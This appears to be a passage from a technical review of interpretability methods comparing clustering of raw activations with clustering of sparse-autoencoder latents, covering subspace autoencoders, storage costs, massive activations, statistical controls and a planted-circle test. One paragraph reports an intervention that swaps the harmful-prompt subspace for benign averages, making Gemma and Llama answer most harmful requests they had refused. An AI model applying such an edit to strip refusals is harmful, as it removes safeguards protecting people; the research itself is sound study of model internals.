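In the year task, replacing one block of 64 dimensions with its value from a prompt about 1701 lowered the total probability of valid years by 29.7 percentage points. The next largest effect was 5.4 points, from a block twice the size. The coefficient averaged 0.71 across all five tests and its three versions, compared with 0.21 for random rotations with the same block sizes and at most 0.38 for blocks of principal components.

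Huang and Hahn tested the two larger models on prompts that contradicted facts the models had learned. One prompt contained the false claim that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, followed by a question about which prize Planck won. Qwen repeated the false answer from the prompt about 60% of the time. Huang and Hahn also replaced both mentions of the name with an invented one, which left the model with no stored knowledge to use, or replaced only the first, which broke the link between the question and the false claim.

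When Huang and Hahn replaced one 256-dimensional block in Qwen with its value from the first kind of altered prompt, the model always gave the false answer. Using the value from the second kind did not change how often the model answered correctly. A 64-dimensional block showed the opposite pattern. Some blocks in Gemma were also specific to one kind of knowledge, whereas in the baseline partitions the two effects tended to rise and fall together. This is good evidence that the division follows the model's computation, although Huang and Hahn chose the best of several training settings for each model. They also caution that the blocks may contain information that helps route the knowledge, such as whether the name is repeated, rather than the knowledge itself.

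### A contest with clusters of SAE latents

Huang and Hahn ran the same GPT-2 tests on subspaces built from clusters of SAE latents. This is the closest thing to a direct comparison between learning subspaces from activations and building them from latents.

They had to adapt Engels and colleagues' procedure because the tests require perpendicular subspaces that together fill the whole space. They processed the clusters in order of either size or average similarity. From each cluster's reconstructions, they removed the directions already assigned to earlier clusters, then kept the strongest remaining directions as a new subspace. Any leftover directions completed the basis.

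When Huang and Hahn linked each latent to its most similar neighbours, as Engels and colleagues did for Mistral, they usually got a few large clusters and many with only a few latents. They ignored clusters of three or fewer latents and accepted only partitions with 5 to 50 subspaces. None of the 16 linking configurations they tried met that requirement, so every score for latent clusters comes from spectral clustering.

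The best partition of each kind had the following Gini coefficients, averaged over the three versions:

| Information changed | Latent clusters | Neighbour distance |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 0.55 | 0.89 |
| Position of repeated name, seventh layer | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Position of repeated name, ninth layer | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Repeated name | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Starting year | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Average | 0.56 | 0.71 |

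Latent clusters were clearly better than principal components, but neighbour distance minimisation scored higher than they did in 12 of the 15 individual comparisons. The scoring slightly favoured it, because its 11 to 13 blocks allow a higher maximum coefficient than the 7 to 9 subspaces from latents. Dividing each score by its maximum narrows the average gap only from 0.15 to 0.13.

Huang and Hahn picked the best settings for both methods using the test scores, which inflates both methods' best scores. But the choice of settings doesn't explain their method's advantage, because 22 of the 24 settings for neighbour distance minimisation beat the best latent clusters. The choice of training text mattered more. Training on OpenWebText instead of the more varied MiniPile lowered their method's best score to 0.61, not far above the latent clusters' 0.56.

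The comparison is therefore evidence for using activations to divide GPT-2's space into about ten large, perpendicular subspaces, but it is much weaker evidence about how to find small features. The best latent partition began with only 10 clusters, whereas Engels and colleagues divided GPT-2's latents into 1,000 to find the weekday ring. Forcing the subspaces to be perpendicular also discards part of any cluster that overlaps with an earlier one, and dropping the smallest clusters may discard some features altogether. The five tests cover names, positions and years in two narrow tasks, and none tests whether a subspace contains a circle or any other shape.

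### More subspaces than dimensions

The dimensions of perpendicular blocks can't add up to more than the dimension of the space, so GPT-2 has room for at most 384 perpendicular planes. The toy example used earlier to count combinations has 1,000 two-dimensional features, which would need 2,000 dimensions to all be perpendicular.

An SAE avoids this limit because its directions can overlap, and in 2026 several researchers extended the idea to whole subspaces. Dalili and Mahdavi call their version a subspace-aware sparse autoencoder (SASA). It has $K$ groups, each with an encoder $E_k$ that reads $r$ coordinates from the activation and a decoder $D_k$ with $r$ directions. Only the $s$ groups with the longest coordinate vectors $E_k x$ contribute to the reconstruction:

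$$\hat{x} = \sum_{k \in T(x)} D_k E_k x, \qquad |T(x)| = s.$$

Sparsity limits how many groups are active, while the coordinates inside an active group can vary freely. This reduces the incentive to split a ring among many latents. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the singular values of each $D_k E_k$, which favours groups that use fewer dimensions than they have. The GPT-2 version has 4,096 groups of six directions, or 24,576 directions in a 768-dimensional space, and uses 20 groups per token.

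On synthetic data, a single SASA group represented a whole circle, sphere or helix, while ordinary SAEs split each shape among many latents. Dalili and Mahdavi also prove that the best possible SASA will use one group for a feature spread evenly over a sphere if the penalty is small enough. The proof covers only a single feature. Whether a trained SASA finds the correct groups when many features are added together is an open question.

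SASA's results on real language models are mixed but promising. In Mistral 7B, the average positions of the 12 months within one group form a complete ring in calendar order. In prompts where a month name was expected, removing that group's subspace from the activation lowered the probability of a month name from 86% to 41%. The remaining 41% suggests that the months are not confined to one group. In other prompts, adding a vector from the subspace raised the probability from 6% to 79%, while control vectors raised it to at most 8%.

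A group can also mix several features or use more dimensions than its feature has. One GPT-2 group responds to days, months, years and seasons, which occupy separate regions of its six dimensions. A token usually refers to only one of these, so the group looks more like a mixture of several features than one irreducible feature. In another synthetic test, groups matched to one-dimensional features had an average effective rank of 7.1 without the penalty and 4.2 with it, so the number of dimensions a group uses is poor evidence of how many its feature has.

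Dalili and Mahdavi compared SASA with three ordinary SAEs on ten families of words in GPT-2, including weekdays, colours and animals. A linear classifier identified the word 86% of the time from the six coordinates of one SASA group, against 69% from up to six latents of the best SAE. This test may have favoured SASA, because they chose the groups and latents by how well each detected the whole family, as measured by $F_1$. A latent that fires on every Monday and nothing else helps tell the days apart, but its $F_1$ score is only 0.25 out of 1 if all seven days are equally common.

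SASA also had two drawbacks in this comparison. Replacing activations with its reconstructions lost 1.3% of the benefit that the original activations give to GPT-2's predictions, compared with 0.3% to 0.4% for the ordinary SAEs. Written descriptions were also slightly less accurate at predicting when a group would fire than when a single latent would.

### Block-sparse featurizers

Researchers at Goodfire developed the same principle independently and tested it mainly on images. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, introduce three block-sparse featurizers, which differ in how they select blocks and whether the directions within a block must be perpendicular. They first tried them on synthetic sums of known manifolds, including circles, spheres and tori. The scores are the share of each manifold's variance that its best-matching block reproduced:

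| Method | Original | Modified |
|---|---|---|
| Block-sparse featurizers | 0.93–0.97 | – |
| SMixAE, another multidimensional autoencoder | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Mixture of factor analysers | 0.38 | 0.88 |
| Ordinary SAE | 0.53 | – |

Fel, Kowal and Byun explain in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* that the SAE could use its best few latents for each manifold instead of just one, but it still did poorly.

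The result for factor analysers is the most relevant to clustering. When Fel and colleagues kept the mixture's learned subspaces but added up their contributions, instead of assigning each activation to one component, the score rose from 0.38 to 0.88. Clustering had therefore found roughly the right subspaces, and most of the error came from assigning each activation to only one of them. However, the example they plot has only six manifolds, which can combine in at most 64 ways, so it is closer to a tightly conditioned set of activations than to ordinary text.

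Dalili and Mahdavi tried a similar combination on unfiltered GPT-2 activations. They ran K-means with 256 clusters, kept 16 principal components from each, and reconstructed each new activation from up to 16 of these subspaces. This explained 84.0% of the variance, compared with 74.5% for a single 256-dimensional PCA subspace. Some of that gain must come from choosing different subspaces for each activation, and a comparison with randomly formed clusters would show how much. Still, the method lets clusters of raw activations overlap and takes little compute. Nobody has yet checked whether any of the subspaces contains a recognisable feature.

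The other main results for block-sparse featurizers come from vision models. In the image classifier InceptionV1, individual neurons and SAE latents each respond to curves at a narrow range of angles, whereas a single block responds to curves at every angle and represents their orientation as a closed loop. In DINOv3, one block tracks how brightly the sun lights an object and another tracks the amount of shadow, whatever the object is. In the image generator SDXL, moving within a block's subspace changed the shape of a pretzel or the style of a hat.

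Fel and colleagues also measured how many bits it takes to describe an activation to a given accuracy. Blocks reduce the bits needed to identify the active directions, because one label covers several of them. With SASA's GPT-2 sizes, for example, identifying the 20 active groups takes about 179 bits, while identifying 120 separate latents out of 24,576 takes about 1,089. Blocks add bits by needing more coordinates and a larger dictionary, but for DINOv3 the total was lowest with blocks of two to four dimensions. Even blocks with 16 dimensions used only about three on average. That average may overstate the dimension of the features if the blocks' spare dimensions hold other information, as they did in SASA's synthetic test.

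Language models may not have the same structure. Fel and colleagues report no results on text and suspect that block sparsity would be a poor fit if applied directly to language, whose features may have a different structure, such as one that changes over time. SASA's ring of months shows that the approach can work for at least one feature in a language model. But that ring was already known, and the results on synthetic shapes and image concepts don't show how many unknown features the approach would find in a language model.

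## What the two strategies cost and how their finds can be checked

Clustering activations takes far more storage than clustering latents, because there are so many more of them. An activation in Llama 3.1 8B takes 8,192 bytes at two bytes per coordinate, so the 100 million that Shafran and colleagues used for each mixture would fill about 819 GB. The decoder directions of an SAE with 65,536 latents fit in 0.54 GB. But clustering latents requires a trained SAE, and training one usually takes many more tokens than clustering activations does.

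### Storage and computation

| | Raw activations | SAE latents |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors to cluster | 819 GB for 100 million activations | 0.54 GB for 65,536 decoder directions |
| All pairwise similarities, at four bytes each | 4 TB for 1 million activations | 2.4 GB for 24,576 latents |
| Parameters to fit | 1.44 billion for a mixture with 32,000 components of rank 10 | 0.27 billion for an SAE with 32,768 latents |
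| Training tokens | 3.6 million for an exemplar dictionary, 100 million for a mixture | about 4 billion for a Gemma Scope SAE |

The pairwise figures rule out spectral clustering for millions of activations. Mixtures and Exemplar Partitioning can discard each batch of activations after using it, so they don't need to store 819 GB.

A common estimate for training a network is six operations per parameter per token. For Gemma 2 2B, whose activations have 2,304 coordinates, an SAE with 16,384 latents has about 75 million parameters, and training it on 4 billion tokens takes about $1.8 \times 10^{18}$ operations. A mixture with 32,000 components has 811 million parameters, about eleven times as many, but one pass over 100 million activations takes about $4.9 \times 10^{17}$ operations, roughly a quarter of the SAE's total. Neither estimate includes running the language model to produce the activations,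 which can take more compute than training the SAE. Shi and colleagues report that the whole Gemma Scope suite took over 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3.

Some SAEs need fewer than 4 billion tokens. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained SAEs for ten models on only 5 million activations each, using each activation about 16 times.

Subtraction also requires an SAE, so anyone who subtracts before clustering has to train the same SAE as someone who clusters latents, unless a public one exists for that model and layer.

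Conditioning removes most of the storage problem. Activations for ten thousand weekday tokens from Llama take 82 MB, and their pairwise similarities take 0.4 GB. Searching the text for day names first and keeping up to 128 tokens of context for each reduces the text the model must process from 50 million tokens to about 1.3 million.

Repeating the search for every common token would still take relatively little compute. Suppose someone collects 10,000 activations for each of 10,000 token types in Gemma 2 2B, and fits 20 planes to each set by K-subspaces with 20 restarts of 50 passes. Assigning the points to planes takes about $1.8 \times 10^{16}$ operations, 1% of the compute needed to train the SAE. Refitting the planes adds to this, but probably not enough to change the conclusion.

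But the search would return 200,000 planes, far more than the 2,500 or so clusters that Engels and colleagues inspected by eye. If 1% of the planes looked like rings by accident, the search would produce 2,000 false positives. Checking the results is therefore likely to take more work than running the search.

### What each check requires

| Check | For raw clusters | For latent clusters |
|---|---|---|
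| Massive activations | drop the affected tokens | drop the tokens and exclude the affected latents |
| Gaussian or shuffled data | cluster the artificial points | train an SAE on the artificial points |
| Untrained model | cluster its activations | train an SAE on its activations |
| Shuffled labels | relabel the points | relabel the points |
| Other random seeds | cluster again, subtracting a different SAE | train another SAE |
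| Irreducibility indices | subtract the background first | use the group's reconstruction |
| Known circles | compare with labelled planes | compare with labelled planes |
| Intervention | change activations within the subspace | change activations within the subspace |

### Massive activations

In many transformers, a few tokens have activations with very large values in a few coordinates. These massive activations often occur at the first position in a text, and researchers link them to attention sinks, which are tokens that attract attention regardless of their meaning. Massive activations can dominate any method that minimises squared distance.

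Delisle and Tan measured the share of the variance along the first principal component, with and without the first position:

| Model | All tokens | Without the first position |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no start-of-text token | 98.2% | 91.3% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 76.5% | 66.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |

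In GPT-2, a clustering of all tokens could explain about 96% of the variance without telling any two ordinary words apart. If a method reproduces the first component almost perfectly, the unexplained share of everything else is

$$U_{\text{rest}} \approx \frac{U_{\text{total}}}{1 - w_1},$$

where $w_1$ is the first component's share of the variance and $U_{\text{total}}$ is the overall unexplained share. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance but left 33% of the rest unexplained.

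Dropping the first token solves the problem in GPT-2 but not in Qwen or Pythia. The K-means experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct dropped only the first token of each document, so it may have kept some massive activations, although scaling every activation to length 1 would have limited their effect. Filtering activations by length is more general. In layer 7 of Qwen3-8B-Base, removing activations more than five times as long as the median discarded 0.8% of tokens and reduced the first component's share from 99.7% to 2.9%. The cutoff needs checking at each layer, because a cutoff of 20 times the median removed nothing in layer 30.

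Clustering latents doesn't avoid the problem, because the SAE is trained on the same activations. Each of Delisle and Tan's SAEs used between 38 and 106 latents to reconstruct the first component, and another training run used different ones. In Llama, these latents fire almost exclusively on the first token, so grouping latents by when they fire could easily put them in one cluster. Excluding latents whose squared cosine with the first component is at least 0.01 removes 0.7% to 3.9% of the active dictionary.

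Very long activations have to be filtered out before an SAE's reconstruction is subtracted, because the subtraction can otherwise add far more variation than it removes. Alibaba's developers left out such activations when they trained the Qwen Scope SAEs. On unfiltered text, one of these SAEs had a squared error outside the first component that was 178 times the variance there.

### Data with nothing to find

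Clustering algorithms return clusters from any data, so a find is weak evidence of a feature until someone runs the same search on data without features. The simplest such data is random points drawn from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. Every Gaussian cloud is reducible, so any plane from it that looks irreducible looks that way by chance. The same comparison would show whether uneven variance explains Heimersheim's K-means scores on Pythia.

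Shi and colleagues describe a related control for SAEs. On GPT-2 activations, the part of the error that shrinks as the dictionary grows fell by about 16% when the dictionary's size doubled. On Gaussian data of matched dimension, it fell by only about 3%. Real activations therefore contain structure that a sparse dictionary can use and that Gaussian noise lacks.

Massive activations have to be removed before fitting the Gaussian. In the real data they form a small, distant clump, but a Gaussian with the same covariance spreads their variance over all the points. Comparing the two would then reveal the outliers instead of any features.

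Beating the Gaussian is only weak evidence of a ring, because clumps of activations around particular words can beat it too. A stricter control keeps more of the real data's structure. *CANNs* (2026) describes a neuroscience toolkit for detecting rings and tori in the joint activity of neurons. It shifts each neuron's recording in time by a different amount, which preserves that neuron's own activity but destroys its coordination with the others, and then repeats the whole analysis. For language models, one could independently shuffle each principal component's values across tokens. This would preserve the covariance and the distribution along each component, but would turn a ring in two components into a filled patch.

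With $S$ shuffled datasets, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(S+1)$. Testing 200,000 planes separately while keeping the chance of any false find at 5% would take about 4 million shuffles. Recording only the highest score from each shuffled search needs far fewer shuffles. If the data contained no real rings, its highest score would exceed all the scores from 99 shuffled searches only about 1% of the time.

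By the earlier estimate, assigning the points in 99 searches of the whole vocabulary takes about as many operations as training one SAE. An equally strict test of latent clusters would require training 99 SAEs. Using Levinson's random groups of latents instead takes less compute, but it tests only the grouping, not the dictionary.

The dictionary needs testing too. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes SAEs trained with some of their weights fixed at or near random values. Shi and colleagues report that these SAEs scored 0.87 on automated interpretability and 0.73 on RAVEL, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for ordinary SAEs. A latent cluster with sensible descriptions, or a good RAVEL score, could therefore come from directions that training barely changed.

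Another useful control is to run the same text through a language model with the same architecture but random weights, which has learned nothing. Shi and colleagues describe such a test on a model trained on chess moves. SAE latents scored 0.48 at identifying board properties in the trained model and 0.11 in a random one. Simple classifiers on the random model still scored 0.89 for castling rights, which correlate with the number of moves played.

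Many clusters of whole activations would probably also appear in an untrained model, since every occurrence of "in" begins with the same random vector. The calendar order of the weekdays should not appear there, because seven random vectors are all about equally far apart. This test takes little compute for raw clusters, but for latent clusters it requires training another SAE.

### Labels and random seeds

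Shuffling labels works equally well for both strategies because it doesn't change the clusters. Rumbelow did this for 1,176 harmful and 1,176 benign prompts in Gemma and Llama. After instruction tuning, 99% of the harmful prompts in Gemma and 100% in Llama fell into regions with no benign prompts, at the layers that separated them best. The separation was weaker before tuning, and it almost disappeared when Rumbelow shuffled the labels, so the size of the regions doesn't explain it. When she clustered the prompts by their words alone, only 27% of the harmful ones fell into wholly harmful clusters, so vocabulary explains much less here than it did on AxBench.

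Labels can also test the order of a ring. Seven names can go around a circle in $6!/2 = 360$ orders, ignoring rotations and reflections, so the weekdays have a 1 in 360 chance of landing in calendar order at random. For the twelve months, the chance is about 1 in 20 million. A ring of months in the right order is therefore much stronger evidence than a ring of weekdays, especially after a search through many clusters.

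*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) adapts a statistical method called Model-X knockoffs to limit the share of false finds among latents that seem to predict a label. But it first keeps only the latents with the highest average strength, which would probably discard those for rare features such as weekdays. All these methods also require labels, so they can't directly check a feature nobody has thought of.

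Repeating the search with different random seeds is a check that needs no labels. Delisle and Tan counted a latent as shared between two training runs if its direction had a cosine of at least 0.7 with that of some latent in the other run. By this measure, the runs shared 44% to 68% of their latents. In the five worst-affected models, the runs shared only 5% to 11% of the 50 latents that mattered most to the model's predictions, mainly because of massive activations. Removing the first principal component before training raised this share to between 73% and 99.5% in every affected model.

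For multidimensional features, the subspaces should match, not the individual directions. If $U$ and $V$ are orthonormal bases for two $k$-dimensional subspaces, their overlap is

$$O(U,V) = \frac{1}{k}\,\lVert U^{\top}V \rVert_F^2,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. The overlap is 1 for identical subspaces and averages $k/d$ for random ones in $d$ dimensions, or 0.0005 for two planes in Llama. Clusters of real activations tend to share high-variance directions, so a fairer baseline is the overlap between clusters that aren't supposed to match.

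If the search includes subtraction, checking a find means clustering again with a second SAE. With the same SAE, any artefact it produces, such as the seven-armed star it can leave from an ordinary circle, would reappear with every seed. Using a second SAE removes much of raw clustering's advantage in compute.

Changing the text is a harder test than changing the seed. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, SAEs trained on different text collections shared 26% to 59% of their latents, while most principal components had no match. The experiment used embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, so the figures may not apply to individual tokens. But K-subspaces uses PCA to refit its clusters, so its subspaces may also depend heavily on the text.

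Agreement doesn't prove that a feature is real, because a Gaussian cloud with uneven variance would also give nearly the same principal components every time.

### Irreducibility in a noisy plane

Engels and colleagues computed their irreducibility indices using only the contribution of one group of latents. Raw activations also include every other feature, and the projections of those features onto the same plane can make the indices too high or too low.

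A strong Gaussian background hides a ring by making the two coordinates nearly independent. The separability index then falls towards zero, which makes the feature look reducible. The mixture index also falls, from 29% for a perfect weekday heptagon to about 8% for a Gaussian cloud, but this makes the feature look less reducible. A ranking that combines the two indices therefore depends on how much weight each one gets.

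A background of separate topics causes the opposite mistake. Suppose each text has one of 20 topics, and each topic has its own direction. The set is reducible because the topics never occur together. But in the plane of two principal components, the topics can appear as 20 scattered clumps. One coordinate then nearly determines the other, and no straight line passes near more than a few clumps. The plane can therefore score about as well as a real weekday ring.

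The indices are therefore more reliable for clusters of SAE latents, provided the SAE has separated the topics from the feature. Clusters of raw activations need conditioning and subtraction before scoring, and their scores need to be compared with scores from shuffled data with the same number of points.

### Known circles and interventions

Any search of GPT-2's seventh layer should find the weekdays, the months and the years of the twentieth century. Their circularity could be scored with a measure from *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), a study of small networks trained on modular addition. The measure uses Fourier analysis to test how closely the leading principal components follow cosine waves as the label increases, and a perfect match scores 1. The researchers called a network circular if it scored at least 0.995. That cutoff is probably too strict for the weekdays in a language model,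 because their leading component often measures intensity instead.

Testing on these three known circles favours latent clustering, because Engels and colleagues found them by clustering latents. Adding features that researchers found in other ways, such as position in a line of text, would make the comparison fairer. Even a perfect score on three circles is also weak evidence of how many unknown features a method would find, because a method with only a 37% chance of finding each circle would still find all three about 5% of the time.

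Interventions can test finds from both strategies equally well, since they require only a subspace. To test the regions of harmful prompts, Rumbelow took the subspace spanned by the regions' means and replaced each activation's component in it with the average component for benign prompts. At layer 14, Gemma then answered 28 of 32 harmful requests and Llama answered 29, although both had refused them all before. Removing an equal number of random directions had no effect. But at layer 18 of Gemma, where the regions separated the prompts best, the replacement worked only 22% of the time. So a model may not rely on a cluster at a given layer, even if the cluster is clear there.

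Random directions are also a weak control. In Llama, two of them contain about 0.05% of the variance on average, so changing them barely changes the activation. A better control would be another cluster's subspace with similar variance. Measuring variance can't replace the intervention, since Shi and colleagues describe a case where the direction with the most variance had no effect on the model's output beyond the first token.

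To show that the model uses the circle and not only the subspace containing it, researchers have to move activations around the circle, as Engels and colleagues did for weekdays.

### A planted-feature test

None of these checks measures how many features a search misses, because nobody has a complete list of the features in a real model. One way to measure this would be to add artificial circles to real activations and count how many each strategy recovers.

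For each chosen token $n$, replace the activation $x_n$ with

$$x'_n = x_n + r\,(\cos\theta_n\, p + \sin\theta_n\, q),$$

where $p$ and $q$ are random perpendicular unit vectors, $r$ is the circle's radius and $\theta_n$ is the token's position on it. The radius should be in units of the background's average standard deviation per coordinate. The test would then run as follows:

1. Plant 100 circles at each of six radii, each on 10,000 tokens.
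2. For half of the circles, choose one token type and let the angle vary with the context. For the other half, choose seven token types and give each a fixed angle, as with the weekdays.
3. Run both searches without revealing the planes or the tokens.
4. Count a circle as recovered if some returned plane has an overlap of at least 0.8 with the planted one.
5. Repeat the searches without planting anything, to measure false finds.

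Both kinds of circle are needed because a filter on single token types can find the first kind but would reduce the second to a point. With 100 circles at each radius, the standard error of a recovery rate is at most five percentage points.

As a baseline, the spiked covariance model predicts that PCA will reach an overlap of 0.8 at a radius of about 2.2, given 10,000 Llama activations with equal background variance in every direction. If raw clustering needs a radius of 6 in real activations, the difference measures how much the other features interfere. Comparing results with and without subtraction would also show how much the SAE helps.

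Latent clustering needs an SAE trained on the altered activations, because an existing SAE was trained without the planted circles. The new SAE could be trained on 100 million tokens, with each circle active on one token in 10,000. With 16,384 latents on Gemma 2 2B, this would take about 3% of the compute used to train a Gemma Scope SAE. The raw search should subtract the new SAE's reconstruction from the activations. Repeating it with the existing SAE's reconstruction would measure how well the raw search finds features missing from an SAE.

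The dictionary's size may affect the result. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) trained SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents on points from a circle, and the larger SAEs divided the circle more finely. This could help latent clustering, but it may leave fewer latents for rarer features.

No published test seems to add circles to real activations, although several come close. Bhalla and colleagues included circles with radii from 0.5 to 3 in their artificial benchmark, but they normalised the shapes so that each contributed equally to the reconstruction loss. Their results therefore don't show how faint a circle can be before a method misses it.

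*Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) comes closer to a real model's geometry by taking its known directions from a trained SAE for Gemma 3 270M, but its activations are still artificial. Each feature is one-dimensional and fires independently on 20% of them, about a thousand times as often as the weekdays in the earlier examples.

*SynthSAEBench* (2026) models how features occur more realistically. Its largest known example has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with hierarchies, correlations and a wide range of frequencies. It matches latents to known directions one to one, so scoring circular features would require matching subspaces instead.

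These benchmarks show why recovery needs to be measured directly. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* describes an experiment with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, in which two kinds of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only three features. Shi and colleagues report that another kind recovered 99.9% of the features, so a planted-feature test should include several SAE designs. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) tested common evaluation scores on artificial data with known features. On one score, a dictionary of 4,096 true features with exactly the right strengths ranked below 11 of 35 trained SAEs.

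A planted circle would still be easier to find than most real features, so the recovery rate is best read as an upper limit. The circle's angle can be independent of everything else in the activation, whereas real features tend to vary with the topic. A random plane also mostly avoids the directions with the strongest background. Drawing the planes from directions in which real activations vary strongly would make the test harder. Because the model never learned to use the planted circles, they can't show whether a search finds the subspaces that matter to the model's output. A second test could check this by deleting the weekday latents and searching for the real ring.
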